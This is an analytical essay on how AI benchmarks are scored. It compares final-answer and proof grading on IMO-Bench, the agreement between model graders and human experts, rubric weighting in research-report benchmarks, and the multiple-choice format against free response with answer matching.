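*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, a Google DeepMind test suite at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. One part has 400 problems with short answers. A model grader checks these against reference answers, and it disagreed with people on only nine of 800 answers. Another part has 60 problems that require a proof, half of them basic and half advanced, and human experts marked every proof. Thirteen models attempted both parts, and the table shows the eight that scored highest on the short-answer problems.

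| Model | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

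The models rank differently on final answers and basic proofs. Grok 4 falls from second to sixth, and GPT-5 rises from sixth to third. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two is 0.88, but much of that comes from the gap between strong and weak models. The seven models from Grok 4 to DeepSeek R1 are within 13 points of each other on final answers. Their basic proof scores range from 29% to 84%, and the rank correlation among them is only 0.39.

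Some of these changes are noise. With 30 problems and marks that are mostly very high or very low, the standard error of a proof score near 50% is about 9 points, so Grok 4 and GPT-5 could easily swap places on another set of problems. The 37-point gap between Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is much too large to be noise, although the two models have almost the same final-answer scores.

On one basic problem, OpenAI's o3 gave the correct answer without a valid proof. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function $g$ that takes all real values and satisfies $g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x$. o3 considered only functions whose graphs are straight lines, $ax + b$, and gave $g(x) = 5x$ as the only solution. A final-answer test would give it full credit, but Luong and colleagues expect that such a proof would earn few or no points at an Olympiad. They found that models often reach correct answers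 this way, by checking simple cases and guessing the rest.

The comparison doesn't isolate the response format, because the two parts use different problems. Luong and colleagues also used the suite while developing Gemini Deep Think, which may have helped Google's models more on proofs than on answers. This second concern doesn't apply when comparing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. o4-mini is 7 points ahead on final answers, while o3 is 17 points ahead on basic proofs and 9 points ahead on advanced ones. A ranking by final answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well models reason, at least among models with similar scores. Someone who only needs correct answers can still use that ranking.

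### Why the middle marks are hardest to assign

Olympiad juries mark each problem from 0 to 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a marking scheme for a 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) problem about the roots of a polynomial. A solution earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. The scheme also caps a proof with a flawed final lemma at 5 points, and one that stops after the first of the three later steps at 3.

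Luong and colleagues use a simpler guideline that gives 7 points for a correct proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly incorrect attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for anything less. Their experts could give any whole number, but most Olympiad solutions get either 0 to 2 or 5 to 7. As in the Vietnamese exam, a partly correct solution earns much less than a proportional share of the points.

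Middle marks still affect the scores. In Ma and colleagues' data, o3 averaged about 2.9 points per problem but scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of problems. Even at 7 points each, those proofs would have contributed less than 2.1 points to the average, so at least a quarter of o3's marks came from incomplete proofs.

Incomplete proofs are harder to mark than complete ones because the grader has to estimate how much of the proof remains, whereas it can confirm a complete proof by checking each step. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) point out in *RefGrader* that this estimate is difficult for a grader that cannot finish the problem by the same route. Knowing a different solution doesn't tell the grader how close the attempt came to finishing.

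Human graders also find the middle of the scale difficult. Mahdavi and colleagues marked their own set of proofs on a four-point scale because they expected people to be less consistent on the full scale. Ma and colleagues had two experts mark 41% of their proofs, and their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. When the experts discussed larger differences, they had to agree on whether a proof deserved 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7, but small differences within the middle bands were a matter of judgement.

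When Mahdavi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only the problem and the proof, it distinguished complete proofs from incomplete ones well but almost never gave a mark below 3, even to proofs that made no progress. Luong and colleagues had models classify 1,000 proofs, divided about equally between correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. Without a reference solution or guidelines, the most accurate model chose the right category 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

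### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

Ma and colleagues measured how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help model graders. Experts marked 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 contest problems. Six models then graded the same proofs with and without this material. The table gives the average difference between the model's mark and the experts' mark, in points out of 7, for five of the six graders.

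| Grader | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helps graders far more than the reference solution does. Once a grader has the scheme, adding the solution improves only o3 and makes the others slightly worse, though some of those differences are within the noise.

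Giving the grader the reference solution and the scheme can change a single proof's grade from near-perfect to failing. For problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, o3 wrote a proof that relied on an inequality that does not always hold. When o3 graded this proof with the reference solution and the scheme, it found the flaw and gave 1 point. Without them, it judged the proof "essentially correct" and gave 7. Ma and colleagues inspected the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most, and found that 16 had a sophisticated presentation but contained a fundamental error.

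Without the extra material, o3 overrated proofs that deserved 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 points. For proofs that deserved 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than it did with the material. Raising the scores of weak proofs and lowering those of strong ones shrinks the gaps between models, and could merge tiers that an expert would keep separate.

Part of the marking scheme's benefit comes from the experts having used the same schemes. A grader given the scheme may understand the proof better, but it may also be reproducing a convention for dividing the 7 points. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 the reference solution and a newly generated scheme for each problem. Its average error was 0.96 with the original schemes, 1.16 with new schemes from Gemini, 1.20 with new schemes written by o3, and 1.33 with no scheme. Between a third and a half of the benefit therefore remains when the grader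 and the experts use different schemes. The experts could also see an AI-generated judgement while marking, which may have brought their marks closer to the model graders' marks.

*RefGrader* provides evidence without that circularity, because the human markers had not used the model's rubrics. Mahdavi and colleagues collected several human solutions to each problem and had Gemini 2.5 Pro find the ones most similar to the proof it was grading. The model then identified the main steps, divided the 7 points among them and marked the proof against this rubric. They tested the method on proofs from MathArena, a website that publishes expert marks for models' contest solutions, and on 90 proofs of problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the weighted kappa between the model's marks and the human marks.

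| Material | MathArena | Shortlist problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| With similar reference solutions | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| With a rubric based on those solutions | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| With the best refinement of the rubric | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The rubric again helps most, even though the grader wrote it. Averaging several runs of the simple grader did not produce a similar improvement, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

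These results also show that a single measure of agreement can be misleading. On MathArena, the simple grader was within one point of the human mark only 32% of the time. A grader that gave every proof the most common mark would have been within one point 56% of the time, even though it could not rank the proofs.

A model grader can favour its own work even when it has a marking scheme. In the study by Ma and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the scheme and the reference solution, yet it overrated its own proofs by an average of 1.42 points and underrated o3's by 0.09. Experts gave o3's proofs an average of about 2.9 points and Gemini's about 2.5. That gap is smaller than the difference between Gemini's two grading errors, so an evaluator who relied on Gemini as the grader would probably have ranked Gemini above o3. When o3 was the grader, it underrated its own proofs by 0.37 points.

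### How closely model graders now agree with experts

The level of agreement looks very different depending on whether the unit is a model or a proof. Luong and colleagues built a grader from Gemini 2.5 Pro with reference solutions and guidelines, and its average scores for 14 models correlated at 0.96 with the experts' on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. But an average over 30 problems hides most errors on individual proofs. If a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points and are independent, the error in the average is

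$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.37$$

points, or about 5% of the scale. The 14 models' scores on the basic problems ranged from 12% to 89%, so errors of that size would hardly affect the correlation. A tendency to overrate every model equally would not affect it at all, and Luong and colleagues found that their grader does tend to overrate. Its scores are good enough to rank models that are far apart, but they recommend that people check individual marks.

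Ospanov, Feng and colleagues examined individual marks in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026). They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and inserted errors that should cost a chosen number of points, producing 48 solutions. Two experts who marked these solutions gave exactly the same mark 58% of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time (weighted kappa 0.76).

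With the marking scheme and a reference solution, every model stayed below 0.70. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, reaching 0.69 when the researchers averaged 16 of its marks for each solution. With the same averaging, GPT-5 reached 0.59, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.55 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.49. Without the scheme and the reference solution, no model exceeded 0.53.

With only 48 solutions, the difference between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be chance, so the best grader may agree with the experts about as well as they agree with each other, though most of the other graders clearly do not. The study did not include GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4, and today's strongest models may well do better.

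The kappas that Ospanov and colleagues report also can't be compared with those in *RefGrader*. Models' own proofs tend to be either nearly complete or nearly worthless, and even a crude grader can tell these apart. Inserting small errors into correct proofs produces more cases in between, which are harder to grade.

The type of proof may also explain why the scheme and the reference solution made some graders in this study worse. With both, Qwen3.5-27B's weighted kappa, averaged over single attempts, fell from 0.45 to 0.29, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.37 to 0.28. Ospanov and colleagues attribute such declines to weaker graders awarding most of the points on each line of the scheme. A solution made from the reference proof has something that resembles every line, so a grader that looks for resemblance will overrate it. In the study by Ma and colleagues, models wrote the proofs on their own,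 and all six graders did better with a scheme.

Even a good model grader with a good scheme makes errors that a human marker would avoid. When Ma and colleagues combined five runs of o3, the marks were more than a point too high on 10.8% of proofs and more than a point too low on 12.2%. Some of the overrated proofs had the sections and lemmas that the scheme led the grader to expect, but their central claim was false. In one of the underrated proofs, DeepSeek-R1 began with a mistake, started again and then succeeded. Human markers judged the final argument, while the grader also penalised the abandoned one.

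### Two grades or three for each criterion

A research report has no equivalent of a complete proof. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports, on 101 requests ranging from historical analysis to consumer advice. People wrote 2,593 criteria for the reports. A model grader marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. Criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between −5 and 5, negative if it describes a fault. If $m_i$ is the grader's mark, the report's score is

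$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Sharma and colleagues also calculated a two-grade version by counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They used macro F1 to measure how closely three model graders agreed with people. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each grade. A grade's F1 is twice the number of criteria to which both the person and the model gave that grade, divided by the number of times the person used it plus the number of times the model used it. Macro F1 ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without making it easier to tell agents apart.

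The drop in agreement is weak support for that conclusion, because macro F1 usually falls when the number of grades rises. Suppose a grader guesses at random but uses each grade as often as people do. If a grade has a share $p$ of the criteria, the grader and the person both choose it in a share $p^2$ of cases, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p^2}{p + p} = p$$

The shares add up to 1, so with $K$ grades the average share is $1/K$. Chance level is therefore 0.50 with two grades and 0.33 with three. The graders' average scores were about 0.73 and 0.55. Rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, these scores become about 0.46 and 0.32. Agreement still falls on this scale, but by less than it does in the raw scores.

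Merging two grades also removes every disagreement between them without making any judgment more accurate. In the following invented example, a person and a model each grade 100 criteria.

| | Model: satisfied | Model: partially | Model: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: satisfied | 37 | 8 | 5 |
| Person: partially | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Person: not | 5 | 7 | 18 |

Macro F1 is 0.53 with three grades and 0.74 with two, both close to the values in *ResearchRubrics*. Merging "partially" and "not" removes the 14 disagreements between them, but the average difference between the person's credit and the model's barely changes, from 0.25 to 0.26. This is because merging reduces half-credit errors but adds full-credit errors. Macro F1 weights both kinds of error equally, while a weighted kappa would not.

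The claim about telling agents apart needs different evidence. The table shows the agents' scores under both versions.

| Agent | Three grades | Two grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The three agents rank in the same order either way, and the gap between first and last is slightly larger with two grades (12.8 points against 11.1). This mildly favours Sharma and colleagues, but a larger gap helps only if the noise does not grow with it, and they report no standard errors for these scores. Three agents are also too few to show whether partial credit would separate close competitors.

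Merging the grades also makes scoring stricter on criteria that describe merits and more lenient on those that describe faults, because half credit and half penalties both become zero.

In mathematics, finer marks seem to carry useful information. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used graders to pick the best one. A grader that could only answer "correct" or "incorrect" picked proofs that experts had given an average of 2.48 points out of 7. Their best grader on the full scale picked proofs averaging 4.14, and always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. The better grader also took the median of five runs, so the scale doesn't explain the whole difference. But a grader with only two marks can't choose between proofs it marks incorrect, and on hard problems it may mark every proof incorrect.

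### Weights and the choice of criteria

A weighted sum lets minor merits make up for serious omissions. In *ResearchRubrics*, criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, meaning that a report that doesn't meet them is fundamentally flawed. Yet a report that fails two mandatory criteria weighted 5 scores the same as one that fails ten optional criteria weighted 1. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish, and they report failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately.

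In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) weight whole questions instead of single checks. They derived their rubrics from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports, sorted into 99 types such as studies of oil and gas producers. For each type, they identified the analytical questions that professional reports repeatedly address, 921 in all, and divided these into 8,160 yes-or-no checks. They call a question "consensus" if most reports of its type address it and "differentiating" if fewer do.

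One question about oil producers asks what advantage a company has over its competitors and whether it will last. It has three required results, and one of them is a comparison with named competitors. A report that offers an industry average instead gets zero for that result, whatever else it includes there. The score for a question is the average over its required results, so adding more checks to a question does not increase its weight. If $c_q$ is the score for question $q$, between 0 and 1, the report's score is

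$$T = 100 \times \frac{\sum_q w_q c_q}{\sum_q w_q}$$

where $w_q$ is 20 for a differentiating question and 10 for a consensus one. Differentiating questions make up 45% of the 921 but carry 62% of the total weight.

Such a choice can determine which agent ranks first. For example, one agent might be better at the standard analysis and another at the less common questions, with both facing the full set of 921.

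| | Consensus questions | Differentiating questions | Equal weights | Double weight for differentiating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 40% | 56.4 | 51.3 |
| Agent B | 60% | 48% | 54.6 | 52.5 |

Agent A leads if all questions count equally or only the consensus questions count, while Agent B leads if the differentiating questions count double or are the only ones counted. Wang and colleagues chose their weights before seeing the agents' results, so they did not adjust them to favour any agent. But two to one is not necessarily the right ratio, since a client who needs dependable standard coverage would have good reason to reverse it.

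The choice of questions also has a large effect on the real agents' scores and ranking. A typical professional report addresses only 54% of the questions for its type, so a rubric based on a single report would omit almost half of them. Wang and colleagues simulated this by scoring ten agents only on the questions that one source report addressed. Scores rose by 10.5 points, and the Kendall correlation with the full ranking was 0.60, which means that nine of the 45 pairs of agents changed order, assuming no ties. Switching from one model grader to another gave a correlation of 0.87, meaning that three pairs changed order. Some of the additional changes may be noise, since a rubric with half the questions is less precise. Still, evaluators who checked only whether two graders agree would miss the larger source of variation.

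Agreement between graders is also only partial evidence that they are right. The two model graders, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, agreed on the individual checks with a kappa of 0.71. When the paper's first author, a finance graduate student, judged 300 checks without seeing the models' verdicts, the kappas with the two graders were only 0.49 and 0.43. The models may share errors, or the human judge may have been inconsistent. Having a second expert judge the same checks would help distinguish these explanations.

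Other tests by Wang and colleagues are more reassuring. Deleting relevant passages lowered a report's score on the affected questions, and padding did not detectably raise scores. In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports tended to score higher, with a correlation between length and score of 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the agents, but this may be because longer reports cover more of what the criteria require.

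### The wording of a rubric

Small changes in instructions can raise or lower a grader's marks. Ma and colleagues gave graders the same marking schemes but varied how strictly they had to follow them. All three graders tested gave average marks 0.3 to 0.4 points lower when told to follow the scheme strictly than when told to accept valid alternative methods. This reduced the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had been too generous, but increased those of o3, which had shown almost no bias. Because an instruction that corrects one grader can make another less accurate, evaluators who switch to a newer model need to check the wording again.

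Sharma and colleagues changed the criteria themselves. Adding short examples to each criterion raised macro F1 by one to four points, but having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. When there were only two grades to choose from, the rephrased criteria brought macro F1 down to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely above the chance level of 0.50.

They conclude that precise wording works better than elaborate wording. But the rewriting may instead have lowered agreement by changing what the criteria required. The people probably judged the reports by the original criteria, so low agreement may show only that the people and the model graders were using different rubrics, as with the new marking schemes for proofs. To test the wording itself, people would also have to judge the reports by the rewritten criteria.

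Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which model graders' verdicts depended on the order of the material, and other work in which graders confused one criterion with another. An evaluator can check for both problems by shuffling the criteria, grading the same responses again and comparing the verdicts. This requires no new responses or human marks.

### Rubric scores and checked results

Even if model graders agreed closely with people, the rubric might not reward work that succeeds. The completeness scores in *RubricAtlas* measure whether an analysis is present, not whether its facts or reasoning are correct. A report could compare a company with named competitors and use the wrong figures for all of them without losing completeness points. An agent can also lead on breadth but not on accuracy. Sharma and colleagues report that Gemini's agent, which leads on their rubrics, produces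 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's produces 31 with 90% accuracy. By those figures, Gemini supplies about three times as many correct citations and about seven times as many wrong ones.

In the cell-biology benchmark scBench-Long, each run has both a rubric score and a checked final result, so the two can be compared directly. Runs with a correct result averaged 75.9% on the rubric, compared with 58.7% for the rest. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the published counts imply that a randomly chosen successful run would outscore a randomly chosen failed one about 80% of the time.

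That is not enough to identify the successful runs. Failed runs are so much more common that, although few of them score very high, they still outnumber successful runs in the top tenth by rubric score. A user who accepted only the top tenth would also discard 78 of the roughly 125 successful runs, or 62%.

Grading with a rubric can catch errors that checking the final result misses, and vice versa. In the problem about increasing functions, o3 reached the right answer without a valid argument, and only an expert reading the proof could tell. In cell biology, an agent can do most of an analysis properly but get the wrong result because of one bad choice near the end.

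## The same question as multiple choice and as free response

The Olympiad comparison of short answers with proofs used different problems for each. Other researchers have given the same models the same questions as both multiple choice and free response. Models usually score higher on multiple choice, but their ranking changes between the two formats in only some studies.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

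Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally describe how the two formats differ. A question $Q$ has a set of correct answers $A_Q$, which may include many wordings of the same fact. In free response, a model sees only $Q$ and must produce a member of $A_Q$. In multiple choice, it also sees one correct answer and several wrong ones, called distractors, and only has to tell them apart. A model that can reliably judge whether any single answer is correct can solve every multiple-choice question by judging each option in turn. But a model that does well at multiple choice may not be able to judge a single answer, because it may be relying on the guarantee that one of the options is right.

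A chemistry question from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge with up to ten options per question, shows how much the options can help. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's gain and answered 2.89 joules per kelvin. With the options, a model could tell that 2.89 is wrong because no option is close to it, and could guess the correct option because it is the only one without a unit. Chandak and colleagues observed that models typically solve a multiple-choice question as if it were open, then try again or go through the options one by one if their result is not on the list.

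Guessing alone also raises scores. Suppose that a model gets a share $F$ of the questions right in free response and guesses among $k$ options on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score is

$$F + \frac{1-F}{k}$$

so a model at 60% in free response would reach 70% with four options and 64% with ten. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, use this as a baseline. If $M$ is the actual multiple-choice score, their measure of what a model gains from the options beyond guessing is equivalent to

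$$E = M - F - \frac{1-F}{k}$$

One study tested 27 models on questions from 15 benchmarks. Multiple-choice scores were a good guide to free-response performance if the models did their reasoning before they saw the options. Large models that reasoned with the options in view scored much higher than they did in free response. Part of that gap may come from the program that graded the free responses, since it marks a number wrong if the model gives extra digits that are incorrect. But strict grading would not explain why the timing of the reasoning matters.

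### Answering without the question

To measure how much the options alone reveal about the correct answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on one part of each benchmark and tested it on another. The last column below shows how far its score rose from chance towards a perfect score.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Classifier | Share of the distance to 100% |
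|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 51% | 46% |

TruthfulQA v2, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, cut the options to two after outside researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked well on the original. MMLU-Pro was also meant to improve on an older test, MMLU, partly by adding distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. These lowered the chance level by 15 points, yet the classifier did slightly better than on MMLU, presumably because machine-written distractors differ from the correct answers in recognisable ways.

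The classifier had learned each benchmark's patterns from hundreds or thousands of examples, which the models under test normally haven't done. The same Qwen model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when asked to choose without any training. The 41% therefore shows how much a model could gain from the options, but is little evidence of how much any particular model does gain.

A model that chooses the right option without seeing the question may have worked out what the question was. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) gave 12 models only the options, and GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the models' written reasoning relied on shallow cues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. The engine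 was the correct answer to the hidden question, which was about exothermic reactions, but the model chose wrongly when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. Often, though, models tried to infer the missing question. When they did, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where they chose the right option and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one.

Balepur and colleagues conclude that such success is not necessarily a flaw in the model or the data. That seems right as a defence against the charge of cheating, although written reasoning is only weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Multiple choice is still a poor measure of producing answers, because a model that reconstructs a question from its options is using both knowledge and help that a person who simply asks the question would not provide.

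Options can also draw a model to a wrong answer. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) adds five borrowed options to questions that originally had five, and shuffles all ten. On 981 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. By the formula above, the lower chance of a lucky guess would account for less than one point of the drop. The model missed 115 questions it had answered correctly with five options, and correctly answered 11 it had missed. In 102 of the 115 new misses, it chose a borrowed option. Unless many of the borrowed options are also defensible answers, the high score with five options partly reflected how easy the original wrong options were to reject.

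### How answer matching works

Chandak and colleagues propose keeping the existing questions and dropping the options. An evaluator first selects questions that make sense on their own and have a single correct answer. The model under test receives only the question and writes a response. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the response and the correct option, and determines whether the response means the same as that option. The score is the share of responses that match.

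Grading a response without a reference answer is usually harder for a model than matching it to one, because the model must work out whether the response is true, which can be almost as difficult as solving the problem. With a reference, it may only need to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit. Matching loses this advantage when many different answers are correct. For example, if the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, it is easy to check a drawing for a loop, but comparing it with one reference drawing is harder and would wrongly reject most correct answers.

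To compare the procedures, Chandak and colleagues used the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems for which a program can check free responses reliably. They measured how well each procedure's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's. Their statistic, Scott's $\pi$, has the same form as kappa, but it calculates the chance agreement $p_e$ from $m$, the average of the two pass rates:

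$$p_e = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

| Procedure | Agreement with the true verdict |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a grader without a reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option to which the model assigns the highest likelihood | 0.07 |

Having the reference answer matters more than the size of the grader. DeepSeek V3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the small Qwen matcher, but without the reference answer it agrees with the program much less than the matcher does.

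In 85% of the multiple-choice grading errors, the model passed a question that it got wrong in free response. The model's true accuracy was about 52%. Together with a $\pi$ of 0.26, these figures imply that multiple choice misgraded roughly a third of the questions and put the model's accuracy at about 76%.

The table is somewhat unfair to the lower three procedures. The matcher and the unreferenced grader judge the same response that the program checked, whereas the other three have the model answer again in a different format. Even a second free response would sometimes disagree with the first. This probably helps explain why judging options separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the true figure, but often passed the model on different questions than the program did. A fairer baseline for multiple choice would be how often two free responses to the same question agree.

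The 0.07 also depends heavily on the task. In that procedure, the evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question, and the model neither reasons nor picks a letter. This suits mathematics badly, because the answer depends on working through steps. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with picking a letter across 22 models. On MMLU, picking a letter gave an average of 63.6% and taking the likeliest option gave 40.1%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, taking the likeliest option gave 70.8% and picking a letter only 34.4%. Two multiple-choice benchmarks can therefore have quite different response formats.

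### Human-graded science and knowledge questions

No program can reliably check free responses to most of MMLU-Pro or to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Two of the researchers therefore graded about 800 responses from four models on each benchmark. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. The final comparison uses the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both criteria.

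The better matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Graders without a reference answer agreed with the humans less, mostly because they accepted wrong answers, and multiple-choice results agreed even less. But the human graders were not experts in every subject and, like the matchers, compared responses with the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, both will make the same mistake, and a grader without it will disagree with the humans when it judges correctly. The comparison is therefore good evidence that models can match answers as people do, but weaker evidence that their verdicts are correct.

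On the GPQA-Diamond subset, models scored over 20 points lower in free response than in multiple choice, and the best free-response score was about 60%. A model that can answer 60% of the questions would score 70% in multiple choice by guessing among four options on the rest, so guessing explains about half of a 20-point gap. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the gap may be different for current ones.

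The ranking of the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues tested also changed when the questions were free response instead of multiple choice. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. With 126 questions, the standard error of a 60% score is more than 4 points, so swaps between neighbouring models are often noise, but some of the changes were statistically significant. Chandak and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the models that rose are tuned for conversation, while developers of open-weight models often advertise multiple-choice results.

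Answer matching also narrows what a benchmark covers. Selecting suitable questions removed more than half of them, including many in law, history and psychology. It left a larger share from science and engineering, where answers are more often unique. A drop in scores on the remaining questions therefore may not apply to the whole benchmark. Proofs, summaries, translations and code need other graders, such as the rubrics and tests described earlier. Chandak and colleagues didn't check whether a model could fool a matcher with a vague response or one that lists several answers. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that excels only under a matcher.

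Answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they are given options and the matcher is cheap to run.

### News questions: lower scores, same order

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots with web search about stories that the BBC had just published in six languages. Their main study used questions with five options. To check the effect of this format, they asked one day's 150 questions both with the options and as free response, which produced 850 complete pairs of answers. Three model graders compared the free responses with reference answers (answer matching), and all three agreed on 94.7% of the pairs.

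Accuracy was 86.9% in multiple choice and between 70.2% and 71.1% in free response, depending on the grader. The six chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats under all three graders. The drop in accuracy ranged from about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to about 22 for GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six, so removing the options mostly widened the existing gaps between chatbots.

With five options, guessing would raise a score of 71% to about 77%, which leaves about 10 points to explain. One question in the main study, on the rate of gun licences in British Columbia, shows where they might come from. GPT-5 calculated about 6.05 per 100 people from figures it had found, then chose the nearest option, "About 6,240 gun licenses per 100,000 people", which was correct. A grader might well have marked 6.05 wrong as a free response.

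The stable order is less impressive than it sounds because the chatbots, like the five agents on Harvey's legal tasks, are few and differ a lot in ability. In the main study, accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Three of the six chatbots were within two points of each other, which is less than the standard error of a score on 150 questions. Gemini 3 Pro's result comes from only 100 questions and excludes Hindi, the language in which every chatbot did worst. There is still good reason to expect the order to hold here, because most errors in the main study came from failing to find the right article, which a chatbot needs in either format.

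### ClinEdge: verdicts that flip both ways

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients, most of them orthopaedic. Six scenarios appear twice, with the same patient and images, once as multiple choice and once as free response. This gives 42 pairs of verdicts, and the two verdicts differ in 16 pairs (38%). In ten of those 16, the system passed only the free-response version, and in the other six only the multiple-choice version.

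Each system answered each version only once, so nobody can tell how many verdicts would have flipped if the systems had answered the same version twice. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan note that a system sometimes gave a different answer to the same case on another date. They conclude that the format effect is real because the confidence interval for the flip rate excludes zero, but chance alone would also produce a rate above zero.

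If format made no difference and all seven systems had the same probability $p$ of passing a given scenario, two independent attempts at it would disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. Estimating $p$ from the 14 attempts at each scenario gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement could be due to chance.

| Scenario | Passed multiple choice | Passed free response | Flips | Flips expected by chance |
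|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical spine | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 | 3.4 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Failed knee fixation | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Hip fracture | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Multiple leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Childhood deformity | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 |

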